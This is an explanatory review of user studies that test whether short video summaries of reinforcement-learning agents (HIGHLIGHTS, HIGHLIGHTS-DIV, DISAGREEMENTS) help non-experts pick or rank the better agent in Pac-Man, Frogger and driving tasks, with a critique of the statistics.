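# Do short behaviour summaries help non-experts rank reinforcement-learning agents? Evidence from user studies of pairwise and overall ranking

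## Behaviour summaries and the two judgements people are asked to make

A behaviour summary is a short set of video clips that shows a person how an artificial agent acts. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that bring in more. They play video games, steer robots through crowds and drive simulated cars. Research on summarising their behaviour for ordinary users took shape when *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) formally defined the problem and tested an automatic way of picking the clips. This research is part of explainable AI, which aims to make automated systems understandable to their users, and it continues. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a section on policy summaries, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a variant of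 the *HIGHLIGHTS* method as the standard video benchmark for testing a newer method.

One practical way to test a summary is to check whether viewers can tell from it which agent is better. The experiments that do this use only a few terms, and one example explains most of them.

### A car approaching its exit

In a self-driving car approaching its motorway exit, the control program is the agent. Its surroundings are the road, the traffic and the car's own position and speed, and a state is a description of all these at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, such as holding its lane or moving over for the exit. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes the agent's goal as making the total of these rewards as large as possible. If the designers subtract one point for every minute of travel and a thousand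 points for a collision, an agent that has learned well from those penalties will reach its destination quickly without hitting anything.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. "In this state, move over" is one entry in the car's policy, which has an entry for every state the car could meet. A trajectory is a run of consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. For example, twenty seconds of driving from the first exit sign to the slip road is a trajectory, which a viewer sees as a clip.

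A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy from then on. Suppose the reward is −1 for each minute of driving. If leaving at the exit means twelve more minutes of driving and missing it means a detour of thirty, a well-trained agent will assign a Q-value near −12 to leaving and near −30 to staying. The gap of 18 points shows that the choice matters, which can't be seen from the next minute's reward because it is the same either way. Amir and Amir contrast the motorway exit with a turn in a city, where the next turning gets the car there at about the same time and the Q-values would nearly match. Their method looks for states with large gaps.

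Q-values are estimates and can be wrong. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, stress that a Q-value is one agent's assessment, and that two agents' values may not be on the same scale. A badly trained car might assign −12 to both options and miss its exit, and nothing in its Q-values would show that the moment was important.

### Why anyone would judge an agent by watching it

Clips of agents are useful when there are no scores to compare, or when the scores measure something other than what the person wants. Otherwise, an engineer with a simulator has little need of clips, because they can run two agents a thousand times each and compare their average scores.

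A score reflects only what the designers chose to reward. The car above trades minutes against collisions at a rate its owner never agreed to. Amitai and Amir point out that some buyers put safety very high while others would give up a little of it for speed, so often no single agent is best for everyone. Even developers may not know what to reward, in healthcare for instance, and changing the reward or the training settings can alter an agent's behaviour in ways nobody expected. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, argue for including a human user in the evaluation, partly to guard against harm from such failings in training.

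Buyers may also have no useful scores. A manufacturer can keep its test results private, or test on roads unlike the buyer's commute. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, want people to be able to tell agents apart before much performance data exists.

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) give the fullest statement of the motives in *Summarizing agent strategies*, a position paper that sets out a research programme. They name three uses for a person's familiarity with an agent: choosing between interchangeable products, working alongside an agent (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot) and deciding how much autonomy to grant it. They also mention legislators, who must decide whether to allow autonomous cars on the road. Ranking experiments test only the first use, choosing between agents. A person could always pick the better of two autonomous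 cars and still not know when to take the wheel, so Amir and colleagues treat the ability to predict an agent's actions and the ability to collaborate with it as separate measures.

People are shown short summaries, rather than left to watch an agent for as long as they like, mostly because much of what an agent does is uneventful. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone watching it learns almost nothing in that time and may have stopped paying attention by the time something important happens. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) makes a similar point about a car on an empty straight road, where viewers learn little about what it would do in an emergency. Comparing agents is even harder, since a good car and a mediocre one can look identical on that road.

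Inspecting the program does not help a layperson either. Amir and colleagues note that people find it hard to get from a system's design to its actual behaviour, and that their mental models of systems tend to be incomplete and unstable. There are also far too many states to list what the agent would do in each one. Even an experienced driver has never considered most of the situations a car's program distinguishes. Other methods explain a single decision, for example by showing which part of the screen a game-playing agent relied on, whereas a clip shows several decisions in sequence. Du and colleagues object to explaining single decisions because many behaviours consist of several decisions that depend on one another, so an explanation of one action can miss the strategy.

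### What goes into a summary

Amir and Amir compare behaviour summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouting agencies make of players. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because scouting videos tend to leave out failures, which a behaviour summary should include.

Their definition is short. From recordings of the agent, choose a set of *k* trajectories,

*T* = ⟨*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ⟩,

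where each trajectory consists of *l* consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them:

⟨(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), …, (*s*ᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩.

The number *k* limits the time and effort a viewer needs, and it makes the choice of clips matter because every dull clip takes the place of an informative one. The number *l* sets how much context surrounds each moment. In the 2018 experiments, *k* was 5 and *l* was 40, so a viewer judged an agent on 200 steps of play. Later work has kept this definition, including *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

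In 2019, Amir and colleagues defined summaries using single state–action pairs instead of trajectories. They also allowed for a version with no fixed budget, which would look for the smallest summary that still covers enough of the possible states. Trajectories make more sense for video because, as Amir and Amir remark, one second of a car's driving reveals very little. A summary need not be a video, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also describes summaries made up of landmarks, the milestones an agent tries to reach, and Amir and colleagues suggest text or static charts for agents with no body to film, such as a program that gives investment advice.

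The definition leaves open which trajectories to pick. A curated summary uses a rule to pick clips that ought to be informative. The rule might favour states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, and it might also avoid clips that resemble each other. A baseline summary uses no such rule and serves as a comparison for the curated one. Amir and Amir used two baselines. One showed the first trajectories the agent produced, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out. The other drew trajectories at random from the recording, so common situations were more likely to appear. In their first experiment, people did significantly better with the random clips than with the opening ones, so the opening clips are easier for any curated summary to beat. A baseline's name doesn't always show how it was made. Du and colleagues call theirs "N-first", but they produced it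 by randomly sampling how the robot's surroundings would behave.

Amir and Amir's curated summaries and both of their baselines show one agent at a time. Amitai and Amir see this as a weakness when the task is to compare agents. Two good agents may well rate the same moments as important and act alike in them, so their summaries look much the same even if the agents differ in many other situations. If the summaries show different moments, the viewer can't see how the other agent would have handled each one. A contrastive summary is a curated summary for two agents together. It puts both in the same situation and shows where they act differently, such as when one car takes the exit and the other drives on.

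In the study by Amitai and Amir, the comparison condition was a set of curated summaries, one for each agent, with no random or opening clips. Any improvement was therefore measured against clips that a rule had already selected, so its size is not directly comparable to that of a gain over random clips.

### Picking the better of two and ordering them all

In a pairwise judgement, a person chooses which of two agents performs better. Amir and Amir asked people which agent they would like to play on their behalf, and paid a ten-cent bonus each time they chose the better performer. The bonus matters because people choosing a stand-in might otherwise prefer a cautious player to a high-scoring one. Du and colleagues asked people to choose the superior of two robots. Both studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used its workers to represent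 members of the public without technical training.

A global ranking puts three or more agents in order from best to worst. Dodge and colleagues argue that this can help even someone who will choose only one, because they may need a fallback. A car buyer might find that the best performer is too expensive or its delivery is delayed, and have to take the second or third choice. A software developer might likewise find that their favourite model is too costly to run. Dodge and colleagues concede that neither person strictly needs the full order; a good shortlist would often do.

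To mark participants' answers, an experimenter needs a ground truth for which agent performs better. Amir and Amir, and Du and colleagues, took agents from different stages of training and used their average score or reward. This makes answers easy to mark, but people are supposed to need clips because scores are unavailable or fail to capture what they want. A viewer who prefers a slower, safer agent is marked wrong if that agent scores lower. The experiments can therefore show whether people recover a known order from clips, but not whether they would choose well by their own standards.

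Rankings are scored more strictly than pairs. Du and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if all three robots were in the right place. Exact-order accuracy is the share of people who get the whole order right. It gives no credit for partly correct rankings, so with six agents, someone who swaps two neighbours scores zero, just like someone who reverses the whole list. Dodge and colleagues suggest more lenient scores, such as the number of agents in the right place or the distance of each agent from its true rank.

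A guess is more likely to be right when people compare two agents than when they rank several. If ties are impossible and a guesser is equally likely to give any order, a guess between two agents is right half the time. Three agents have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so a guess at the exact order is right 1/6 of the time, or about 17%. For six agents, the chance is 1/720, or roughly 0.14%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance for a pair, but three times the chance level for the exact order of three agents. If the 40 people in Du and colleagues' study had all guessed at an order of three, six or seven would have been right by luck. If the ten people in Dodge and colleagues' study had guessed at their order of six, the expected number of correct rankings would have been 1/72.

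A ranking is exactly right only if every pair within it is in the right order, so part of any drop in accuracy from pairs to rankings comes from the task itself. We can therefore learn little about how much people understood by comparing the two percentages directly.

The remaining questions for the experiments are whether curation raises accuracy above what people achieve with baseline clips, and whether people who choose well between two agents also get whole rankings right. There is much more evidence on curation than on rankings, because the clip studies of 2018 and 2022 both asked people to choose between two agents. Dodge and colleagues had people rank six agents, but from interactive explanations of whole games rather than short summaries. Du and colleagues asked the same participants to make both judgements, using three robots.

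## Choosing between Pac-Man agents from highlight clips (2018)

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, their method of picking clips, on agents that play a version of Ms Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A small pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. For a short time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move at random.

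### How HIGHLIGHTS scores a moment

HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state *s* as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in that state:

*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost immediately to the left. Moving left would end the game, so a well-trained agent gives that move a Q-value of about 0, as no more points would follow. Moving right or up leads away from the ghost, and these moves have Q-values of 420 and 390. The importance of the state is 420 − 0 = 420. Now suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor with pellets to the left and right, the only two directions it can move. The Q-values are 410 and 400, so the importance is 410 − 400 = 10. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, plotted the importance of each state in a typical Pac-Man game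 and found values between 0 and 500, with periodic peaks.

Torrey and Taylor used the formula to decide when a trained "teacher" agent should advise a "student" agent that was still learning. The teacher could give advice only a limited number of times, and it did better when it saved that advice for important states. Torrey and Taylor calculated importance from the teacher's Q-values because the student's were still unreliable. HIGHLIGHTS instead uses the Q-values of the agent it is summarising, even if that agent is poorly trained. Amir and Amir suggest combining several agents' estimates to guard against a weak agent's errors.

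They also warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of available actions. Adding an action to a state can widen the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values but never narrow it, so junctions tend to score higher than corridors just because they offer more moves. This matters less in Pac-Man, which has at most four moves, than it would for an agent with dozens of actions. Some of those actions would nearly always be terrible, and a competent agent would never consider them. For example, a car on a motorway could swerve into the barrier at almost any time, so almost every moment of the drive would look important.

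In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) later changed the formula for Pac-Man, subtracting the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used the revised formula in its Pac-Man study but kept the original for a driving task. In the junction example, the revised formula gives 420 − 390 = 30, while the corridor still scores 10. The revision stops one terrible option from dominating the score, but it gives a low score to a narrow escape if Pac-Man had two equally good ways out.

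### From 50 games to five clips

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps a list of the five most important moments so far. At each step, it records the state and the agent's action, keeping only the latest 40 steps, and calculates the state's importance. The list starts empty, so the first few moments are added regardless of their importance. Once the list is full, a new moment replaces the least important one only if it is more important.

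After adding a moment, the program waits for ten more steps and saves the latest 40 as a clip. The clip therefore shows the 29 steps leading up to the important moment, the moment itself and the agent's next ten steps. In Torrey and Taylor's description of the game, Pac-Man needs four moves to get from one small pellet to the next, so 40 steps cover a distance of about ten pellets.

To stop clips from overlapping, the program also waits 50 steps after adding one moment before it can add another, so it can miss a more important one. For example, if a ghost comes close at step 300 (importance 250) and even closer at step 320 (importance 400), HIGHLIGHTS may add the first moment and skip the second. The saved clip would end at step 310, before the closer call. Amir and Amir chose to process the games step by step because this takes less memory and computing time, and because the program could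 then run while an agent is still learning. They note that the method could easily work from complete recordings instead.

A list chosen only by importance can fill up with near-copies of the same event. Five narrow escapes, for example, would show little about whether an agent can hunt ghosts. Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, in which a new moment can replace the most similar moment on the list instead of the least important one. This requires a measure of the difference between two states. If each state is a list of numbers, such as distances to ghosts and pellets, the program can use the straight-line distance between the two lists.

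Suppose the list holds four narrow escapes, with importance scores of 400, 390, 380 and 370, and one approach to a power pellet, with a score of 150. The agent then makes another narrow escape, which scores 385. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet moment with the new escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the most similar moment on the list, presumably one of the other escapes, and keep whichever scored higher, so the power pellet moment would stay.

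The variant is better at keeping variety already on the list than at adding more, because a moment unlike anything on the list must still be more important than its nearest match to get in. If escapes scoring 370 or more filled all five places, a power-pellet approach scoring 150 could not be added.

### The agents and the task

Amir and Amir trained three agents of the same design for different lengths of time. The weak agent trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the middle agent trained for 400 games and averaged 2,732, and the strong agent trained for 2,000 games and averaged 3,826. Even the weak agent could play reasonably well, since Torrey and Taylor report that random moves earn about 250 points in their version of the game and that a perfect score is 5,600.

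Amir and Amir classed the pairs by how hard they were to judge, based on the gap between the agents' scores. Weak–middle was the hard pair (the middle agent scored 21% more), middle–strong the medium pair (the strong agent scored 40% more) and weak–strong the easy pair (the strong agent scored 69% more).

The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with both the opening-clip and random-clip baselines. The second experiment dropped the opening clips and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. No summary showed the agent's score, so people had to judge the agents by how they played.

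Amir and Amir recruited 40 Mechanical Turk workers for the first experiment and 48 for the second. Participants read a tutorial on the game and had to pass a quiz on its rules. Each person then made nine choices, one for every combination of agent pair and summary type. For each choice, they watched summaries of two agents, both made by the same method, and picked the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They also explained the choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to 90 cents for correct choices.

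Everyone saw every type of summary, so a difference between types can't come from one group being better at the task than another. But each agent pair had only 40 or 48 answers with each summary type. With 40 answers, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference on a single pair.

### Which agents people chose

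Amir and Amir plot the accuracy for each pair in bar charts and report the differences between summary types as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and an odds ratio compares the odds under two conditions. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, their odds would be 60/40 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of HIGHLIGHTS would raise the odds to 3.57, or 78% accuracy. They describe ratios from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, from 3 to 5 as medium and above 5 as large. They used a form of logistic regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, and corrected for the number of tests.

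| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | Test result | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS over opening clips | 12.09 | χ² = 49.79, p < 0.001 | All three pairs |
| First (40 people) | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 2.38 | χ² = 6.93, p ≈ 0.008 | Middle–strong only |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 3.06 | χ² = 20.69, p < 0.001 | Across the three pairs together |
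| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 5.15 | χ² = 27.28, p < 0.001 | Across the three pairs together |
| Second (48 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 | χ² = 7.16, p = 0.007 | Weak–middle only |

The p-value for the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips in the first experiment is recalculated from the χ² value. It doesn't match the 0.001 that Amir and Amir report, but the advantage is significant with either value.

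The largest effect in the table is the least informative about curation, because the opening clips were so poor. They were especially misleading for the weak–strong pair, which should have been the easiest. Participants often described the strong agent as taking risks, and Amir and Amir suspect it took more of them early in the game. Its HIGHLIGHTS clips showed that it could lure ghosts towards a power pellet and then eat them, but the opening clips didn't, so their viewers could see the risks without seeing why they were worth taking.

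In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped only slightly more than random clips, and the benefit was clear only for the middle–strong pair. Amir and Amir think the weak and middle agents were too alike for any summary to separate them easily, while the weak and strong agents were so different that random clips were enough. This is plausible, but with so few answers per pair, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the summaries were equally good.

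The second experiment gives stronger evidence that curating clips helps. HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and its advantage didn't vary detectably between pairs, so Amir and Amir estimated a single effect for all three. When they combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better on every pair.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the weak–middle pair. Part of this gap arose because people did worse with HIGHLIGHTS on that pair than in the first experiment, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS answers from both experiments. In 2019, Amir and colleagues wrote that considering coverage had "substantially improved" people's ability to assess agents. That description fits only the weak–middle pair, since the original study found no significant improvement for the other two.

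The participants' explanations suggest how the extra variety helped. Many mentioned a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clip in which a ghost caught the weak agent, or noted that the middle agent ate ghosts. People who judged this pair from HIGHLIGHTS clips more often relied on a general impression or on how much of the board was clear. The improvement may therefore have depended on one or two revealing clips. Amir and Amir mention that different people could see different random clips, which implies that everyone saw the same curated ones. If so, the tests show that other people would probably do well with those videos, but not how often the method would produce equally useful videos for other agents. In a later Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat clips of commonly visited states, with agents trained by deep learning, which makes a lucky set of clips a less likely explanation.

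### Confidence and helpfulness

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose more accurately between the middle and strong agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Of the other two pairs, they were more confident with random clips on one and with HIGHLIGHTS on the other. Amir and Amir label both results "low-difficulty", so it isn't clear which belongs to the weak–middle pair and which to the weak–strong pair.

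The second experiment found no difference in confidence between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, although accuracy clearly differed. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did on the weak–middle pair (odds ratio 3.68), where it also made them more accurate, and on the weak–strong pair (odds ratio 2.82), where it did not significantly improve accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. Someone choosing an agent without access to its scores would have the same difficulty, so their confidence would be weak evidence that they had chosen correctly.

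After choosing between agents, participants compared summaries of a single agent made by two different methods. They rated which summary was more helpful for judging the agent's abilities, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference. In the first experiment, the median ratings favoured HIGHLIGHTS, at 6 against opening clips and 5 against random clips. The preference was statistically significant only for summaries of the strong agent, where the medians were 7 and 6.

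Amir and Amir offer two explanations. The strong agent had more skills to show, so the choice of clips mattered more. The less trained agents also had less accurate Q-values, which may have led HIGHLIGHTS to choose worse moments. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, but the second would be a serious limitation for a tool meant to help people spot weak agents.

In the second experiment, people leaned towards HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS for the middle agent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). They had no preference between the two for the strong agent. These ratings add little to the evidence for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which comes mainly from the choices people made between the weak and middle agents.

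### Three pairs without a ranking

The study provides good evidence that, for these Pac-Man agents, curated clips helped people without technical training pick the better of two. Participants did not rank all three agents directly, but each judged all three pairs with every type of summary, so anyone who got all three right with one type had implied the correct ranking. Amir and Amir don't report how many people did so, and we can't calculate it from the accuracy for each pair. If 80% of people were right on each pair, anywhere from 40% to 80% could have been right on all three, depending on how often the same people made the mistakes.

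Amir and Amir suggested that people choosing between agents might learn more from situations where the agents act differently, which is the idea behind contrastive summaries. Only two of the 29 works on policy summaries in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compare policies.

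## Comparing similar Frogger agents from clips of their disagreements (2022)

Two competent agents can have near-identical highlights even if they play differently elsewhere, so Amitai and Amir wanted a summary made for both agents together. They tested the idea mainly on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log until it reaches an empty lily pad. Separate highlights of two good Frogger agents might both show the frog dodging a car and landing its last jump, and little else.

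Amitai and Amir designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS to make contrastive summaries. They cite social science findings that people prefer contrastive explanations. Those explanations usually concern why someone did one thing rather than another, whereas DISAGREEMENTS contrasts the choices of two agents.

### Finding the moments where two agents part

A disagreement state is a state *s* where the two agents' policies, π₁ and π₂, choose different actions, so π₁(*s*) ≠ π₂(*s*). Most games have too many states to check them all, so DISAGREEMENTS finds disagreement states by running the agents in a simulator. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, and at every step the program also looks up what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. Both agents always choose the action with the highest Q-value, so each has a definite choice in every state.

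Suppose the frog is on a log, and the Leader would jump up while the Disagreer would jump left. The program saves this state, lets the Disagreer jump left and continue alone for *h* steps (5 in Frogger), and records where it goes. It then returns the Disagreer to the saved state and continues the Leader's game until the next disagreement. The clip shows the agents travelling together before the disagreement, then the separate path each takes after it. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) gives an example from a driving simulator, where two cars start in the same position and one stays in the top lane while the other moves to the bottom lane.

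The Leader determines which situations come up. For example, if a weak agent leads and keeps getting run over, few clips will show the river. The program therefore simulates ten games with one agent leading, then ten with the other leading.

The definition of a disagreement works well only if agents choose from a fixed list of actions. Du and colleagues point out that two robots that can steer by any amount will almost never choose exactly the same action, so they would disagree in virtually every state. They also object that the algorithm gives little guidance on which situations to explore. Their own method searches for revealing scenarios instead.

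### Scoring a disagreement by where it leads

Ten games can contain more disagreements than anyone would want to watch, so the program ranks them. In the first version of their paper, posted in February 2021, Amitai and Amir considered a score based on how strongly each agent preferred its own action to the other's. But two agents can disagree strongly and still end up in the same place a few steps later, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, so they chose a score that compares the states the agents reach after *h* steps.

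The two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the program first converts each agent's values to a scale from 0 to 1:

*Q*′ = (*Q* − min *Q*) / (max *Q* − min *Q*)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest Q-values that the agent assigns anywhere. If these are −200 and 800, a Q-value of 600 becomes (600 + 200) / 1,000 = 0.8. An agent's value for a state is its highest converted Q-value there. The program adds the two agents' values to get a joint value *V*(*s*) for the state. If the Leader ends up in state *x* and the Disagreer in state *y*, the importance of their disagreement is

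*Im* = |*V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*)|

Suppose the Leader's frog ends up beside an empty lily pad and the Disagreer's ends up stuck behind traffic. The Leader values the first state at 0.9 and the Disagreer values it at 0.8, so its joint value is 1.7. The Leader values the second state at 0.3 and the Disagreer values it at 0.4, so its joint value is 0.7. The importance of the disagreement is |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.0, which is high on a scale from 0 to 2.

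Using both agents' values gives some protection against one agent's mistakes, as Amir and Amir had suggested for HIGHLIGHTS, but it also makes opposite preferences cancel out. For example, a fast car and a cautious car might choose different actions, each reaching a state that it values at 0.9 and the other car values at 0.3. Both states then have a joint value of 1.2, so the importance is zero. The score favours moments where both agents value the same outcome less. This suits a test of which agent is better, but it could leave out the trade-offs that matter most to a buyer choosing between speed and safety.

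The program puts the five highest-scoring clips in the summary, with some rules to limit repetition. No two clips may start or end in the same state, and in Frogger no two may share more than three states. The program also rejects clips in which both agents pass through the same state just before the end. Amitai and Amir also tried to avoid redundant clips in the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so the new method was not the only one designed to show varied clips.

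### Three competent frogs

Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents. The expert trained for 2,000 games and averaged about 110,000 points. The limited-vision agent trained for just as long but was less able to perceive approaching cars, and averaged about 55,000. The mid-range agent had normal vision but trained for only 1,000 games, and averaged about 50,000. All three could play reasonably well. In an earlier experiment, Amitai and Amir had confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare Frogger agents whose skills differed substantially.

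Seventy-four Mechanical Turk workers took part. Each was randomly assigned one type of summary, whereas participants in the Pac-Man study had seen every type. The workers learned the game and their type of summary, and passed quizzes on both. They then judged all three pairs of agents in random order. For each pair, they chose the better performer, explained the choice and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They could pause and replay the videos as often as they liked. Each worker earned $3 plus ten cents for every correct choice.

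For each pair, the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent. The DISAGREEMENTS group also watched two videos, but each showed both agents, marked by coloured rectangles. The agents swapped the roles of Leader and Disagreer between videos. Every summary contained five clips of ten states, much less play than in the Pac-Man study, where each clip lasted 40 steps.

Amitai and Amir show the success rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages. However, the first version of the paper gives effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, from which we can work out the differences between the groups. When every answer is either right or wrong, this correlation equals one group's success rate minus the other's, so an effect size of 0.488 means a gap of about 49 percentage points.

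| Pair | Average scores | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS over HIGHLIGHTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited-vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 percentage points | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 percentage points | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limited-vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

The published paper prints the first two p-values as "1.6⁻⁵" and "1.7⁻⁵". Read literally, these are about 0.10 and 0.07, which are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. This must be a typographical error, because a 49-point gap between two groups of about 37 people gives a p-value close to those in the table.

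These differences are large, and they limit how well the HIGHLIGHTS group can have done. No group can score above 100%, so at most about 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group chose correctly on each pair that included the expert. At best, they did about as well as chance, even though the expert scored at least twice as much as either rival. In the Pac-Man study, Amir and Amir called a pair easy when one agent scored 69% more than the other. A large gap in scores evidently doesn't guarantee that people can see a difference in separate clips.

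### The expert that looked indecisive

One unlucky clip seems to be part of the explanation. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries often wrote that the expert was indecisive, and one of them thought the mid-range agent "seems to have a plan". Amitai and Amir attributed these comments to a clip of the expert's frog leaping between logs, apparently undecided. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not repeat the test without the clip.

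If they are right, the result depends heavily on that clip. HIGHLIGHTS summarises an agent without regard to its opponent, so the expert's clips would have been the same in both of its comparisons. One unfortunate clip could therefore have hurt the HIGHLIGHTS group twice, and the two gaps of 49 points aren't independent evidence that separate summaries fail. Amitai and Amir take the result as evidence of the limits of independent summaries. This is partly fair, because a contrastive clip would have shown what the other frog did from the same log. But another set of highlights might have made the expert look much better.

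The comparison without the expert avoids this problem, and there the advantage of DISAGREEMENTS was half as large. But the correct answer is also least certain for this pair. The limited-vision agent averaged only 5,000 points more than the mid-range agent, and Amitai and Amir calculated each average from just ten games. If each agent's score typically varied by 10,000 points from game to game, two equally good agents would have ten-game averages at least 5,000 points apart about a quarter of the time. If the mid-range agent were actually better, the participants marked wrong would have been right, and HIGHLIGHTS would have come out ahead on this pair.

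### Better clips or a better display?

The DISAGREEMENTS group saw different clips from the HIGHLIGHTS group, in a different format. Both agents appeared on one screen, so viewers did not have to remember one agent's video while watching the other's. Each agent also appeared in ten clips per comparison instead of five, although half of each contrastive clip was the shared run-up. Amitai and Amir also slowed the contrastive videos down, according to the first version of the paper. Any of these differences might have helped people choose, whether or not the algorithm had found especially informative moments.

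A better test would show both agents on one screen in every condition and vary only the situation shown. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) came close to this with a different task. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid, and corrected its moves. The program then offered a replacement policy, chosen from a pre-trained set for its agreement with the corrections. In three of the four groups, participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The fourth group saw no demonstration and made no choice.

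Each participant went through five of these updates. Among the 280 people analysed, those who saw the most contrasting board were better at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards than those who saw a random board (p < 0.0001) or the familiar board (p = 0.003). People tend to assume that an update is an improvement, and the contrasting board's advantage over the familiar one was greatest when the new policy was worse than the old one. In those cases, 72.7% of the choices in the contrast group were correct, compared with 42.0% in the familiar-board group.

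The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Solomon and colleagues report a test statistic of 23,858 for the comparison with random boards. With one result per person, groups of 73 and 76 could produce a statistic of at most 73 × 76 = 5,548, so the test must have treated each decision as a separate observation, even though decisions by the same person are not independent. The study is still good evidence that the choice of situation can matter when the display stays the same.

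Solomon and colleagues' study does not show that DISAGREEMENTS chose its clips well, because they picked the contrasting board using the policies' actual scores, while DISAGREEMENTS relies on the agents' own estimates. Anyone with those scores could already tell which policy did better. No group watched the two policies in separate videos, so the study also can't show how much of the improvement in Frogger came from putting both agents on one screen.

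### Recognising what a driver cares about

Amitai and Amir asked about behaviour instead of performance in their second experiment, which was not in the first version of the paper. They trained three agents to drive on an endless motorway and rewarded all of them for avoiding collisions. They also rewarded one for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, and the third for driving fast in the rightmost lane. None of the three is simply the best driver, so the task is closer to that of a car buyer with their own preferences.

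Forty-five Mechanical Turk workers each saw both types of summary. To keep the task manageable, Amitai and Amir used two pairs of agents and left out the clear-lane and distance-keeping pair, whose rewards were similar. For each pair, participants answered two questions about which agent showed a particular trait more strongly. The rewards determined the correct answers.

DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on the pair of the right-lane and distance-keeping agents (p = 0.014), mostly because of one question and another unlucky set of highlights. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it in the rightmost lane, which made it seem to prefer that lane. On one question about the clear-lane and right-lane agents, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some of its clips showed the clear-lane agent with no vehicles in its lane, so it drove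 faster than the right-lane agent and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

The evidence is too weak to support Amitai and Amir's conclusion that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour. Failing to find a significant difference among 45 people doesn't establish that two methods are equally good, and the one clear advantage depended on a coincidence in the clips. The importance score may also be a poor fit for this task. Agents trained on different rewards can each prefer where they ended up, and the score gives those disagreements little weight.

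### Confidence stayed the same

In both experiments, Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between the two types of summary. In Frogger, the new method greatly improved participants' accuracy without detectably raising their confidence. If the researchers had measured only confidence and satisfaction, they would have had little reason to prefer the new method.

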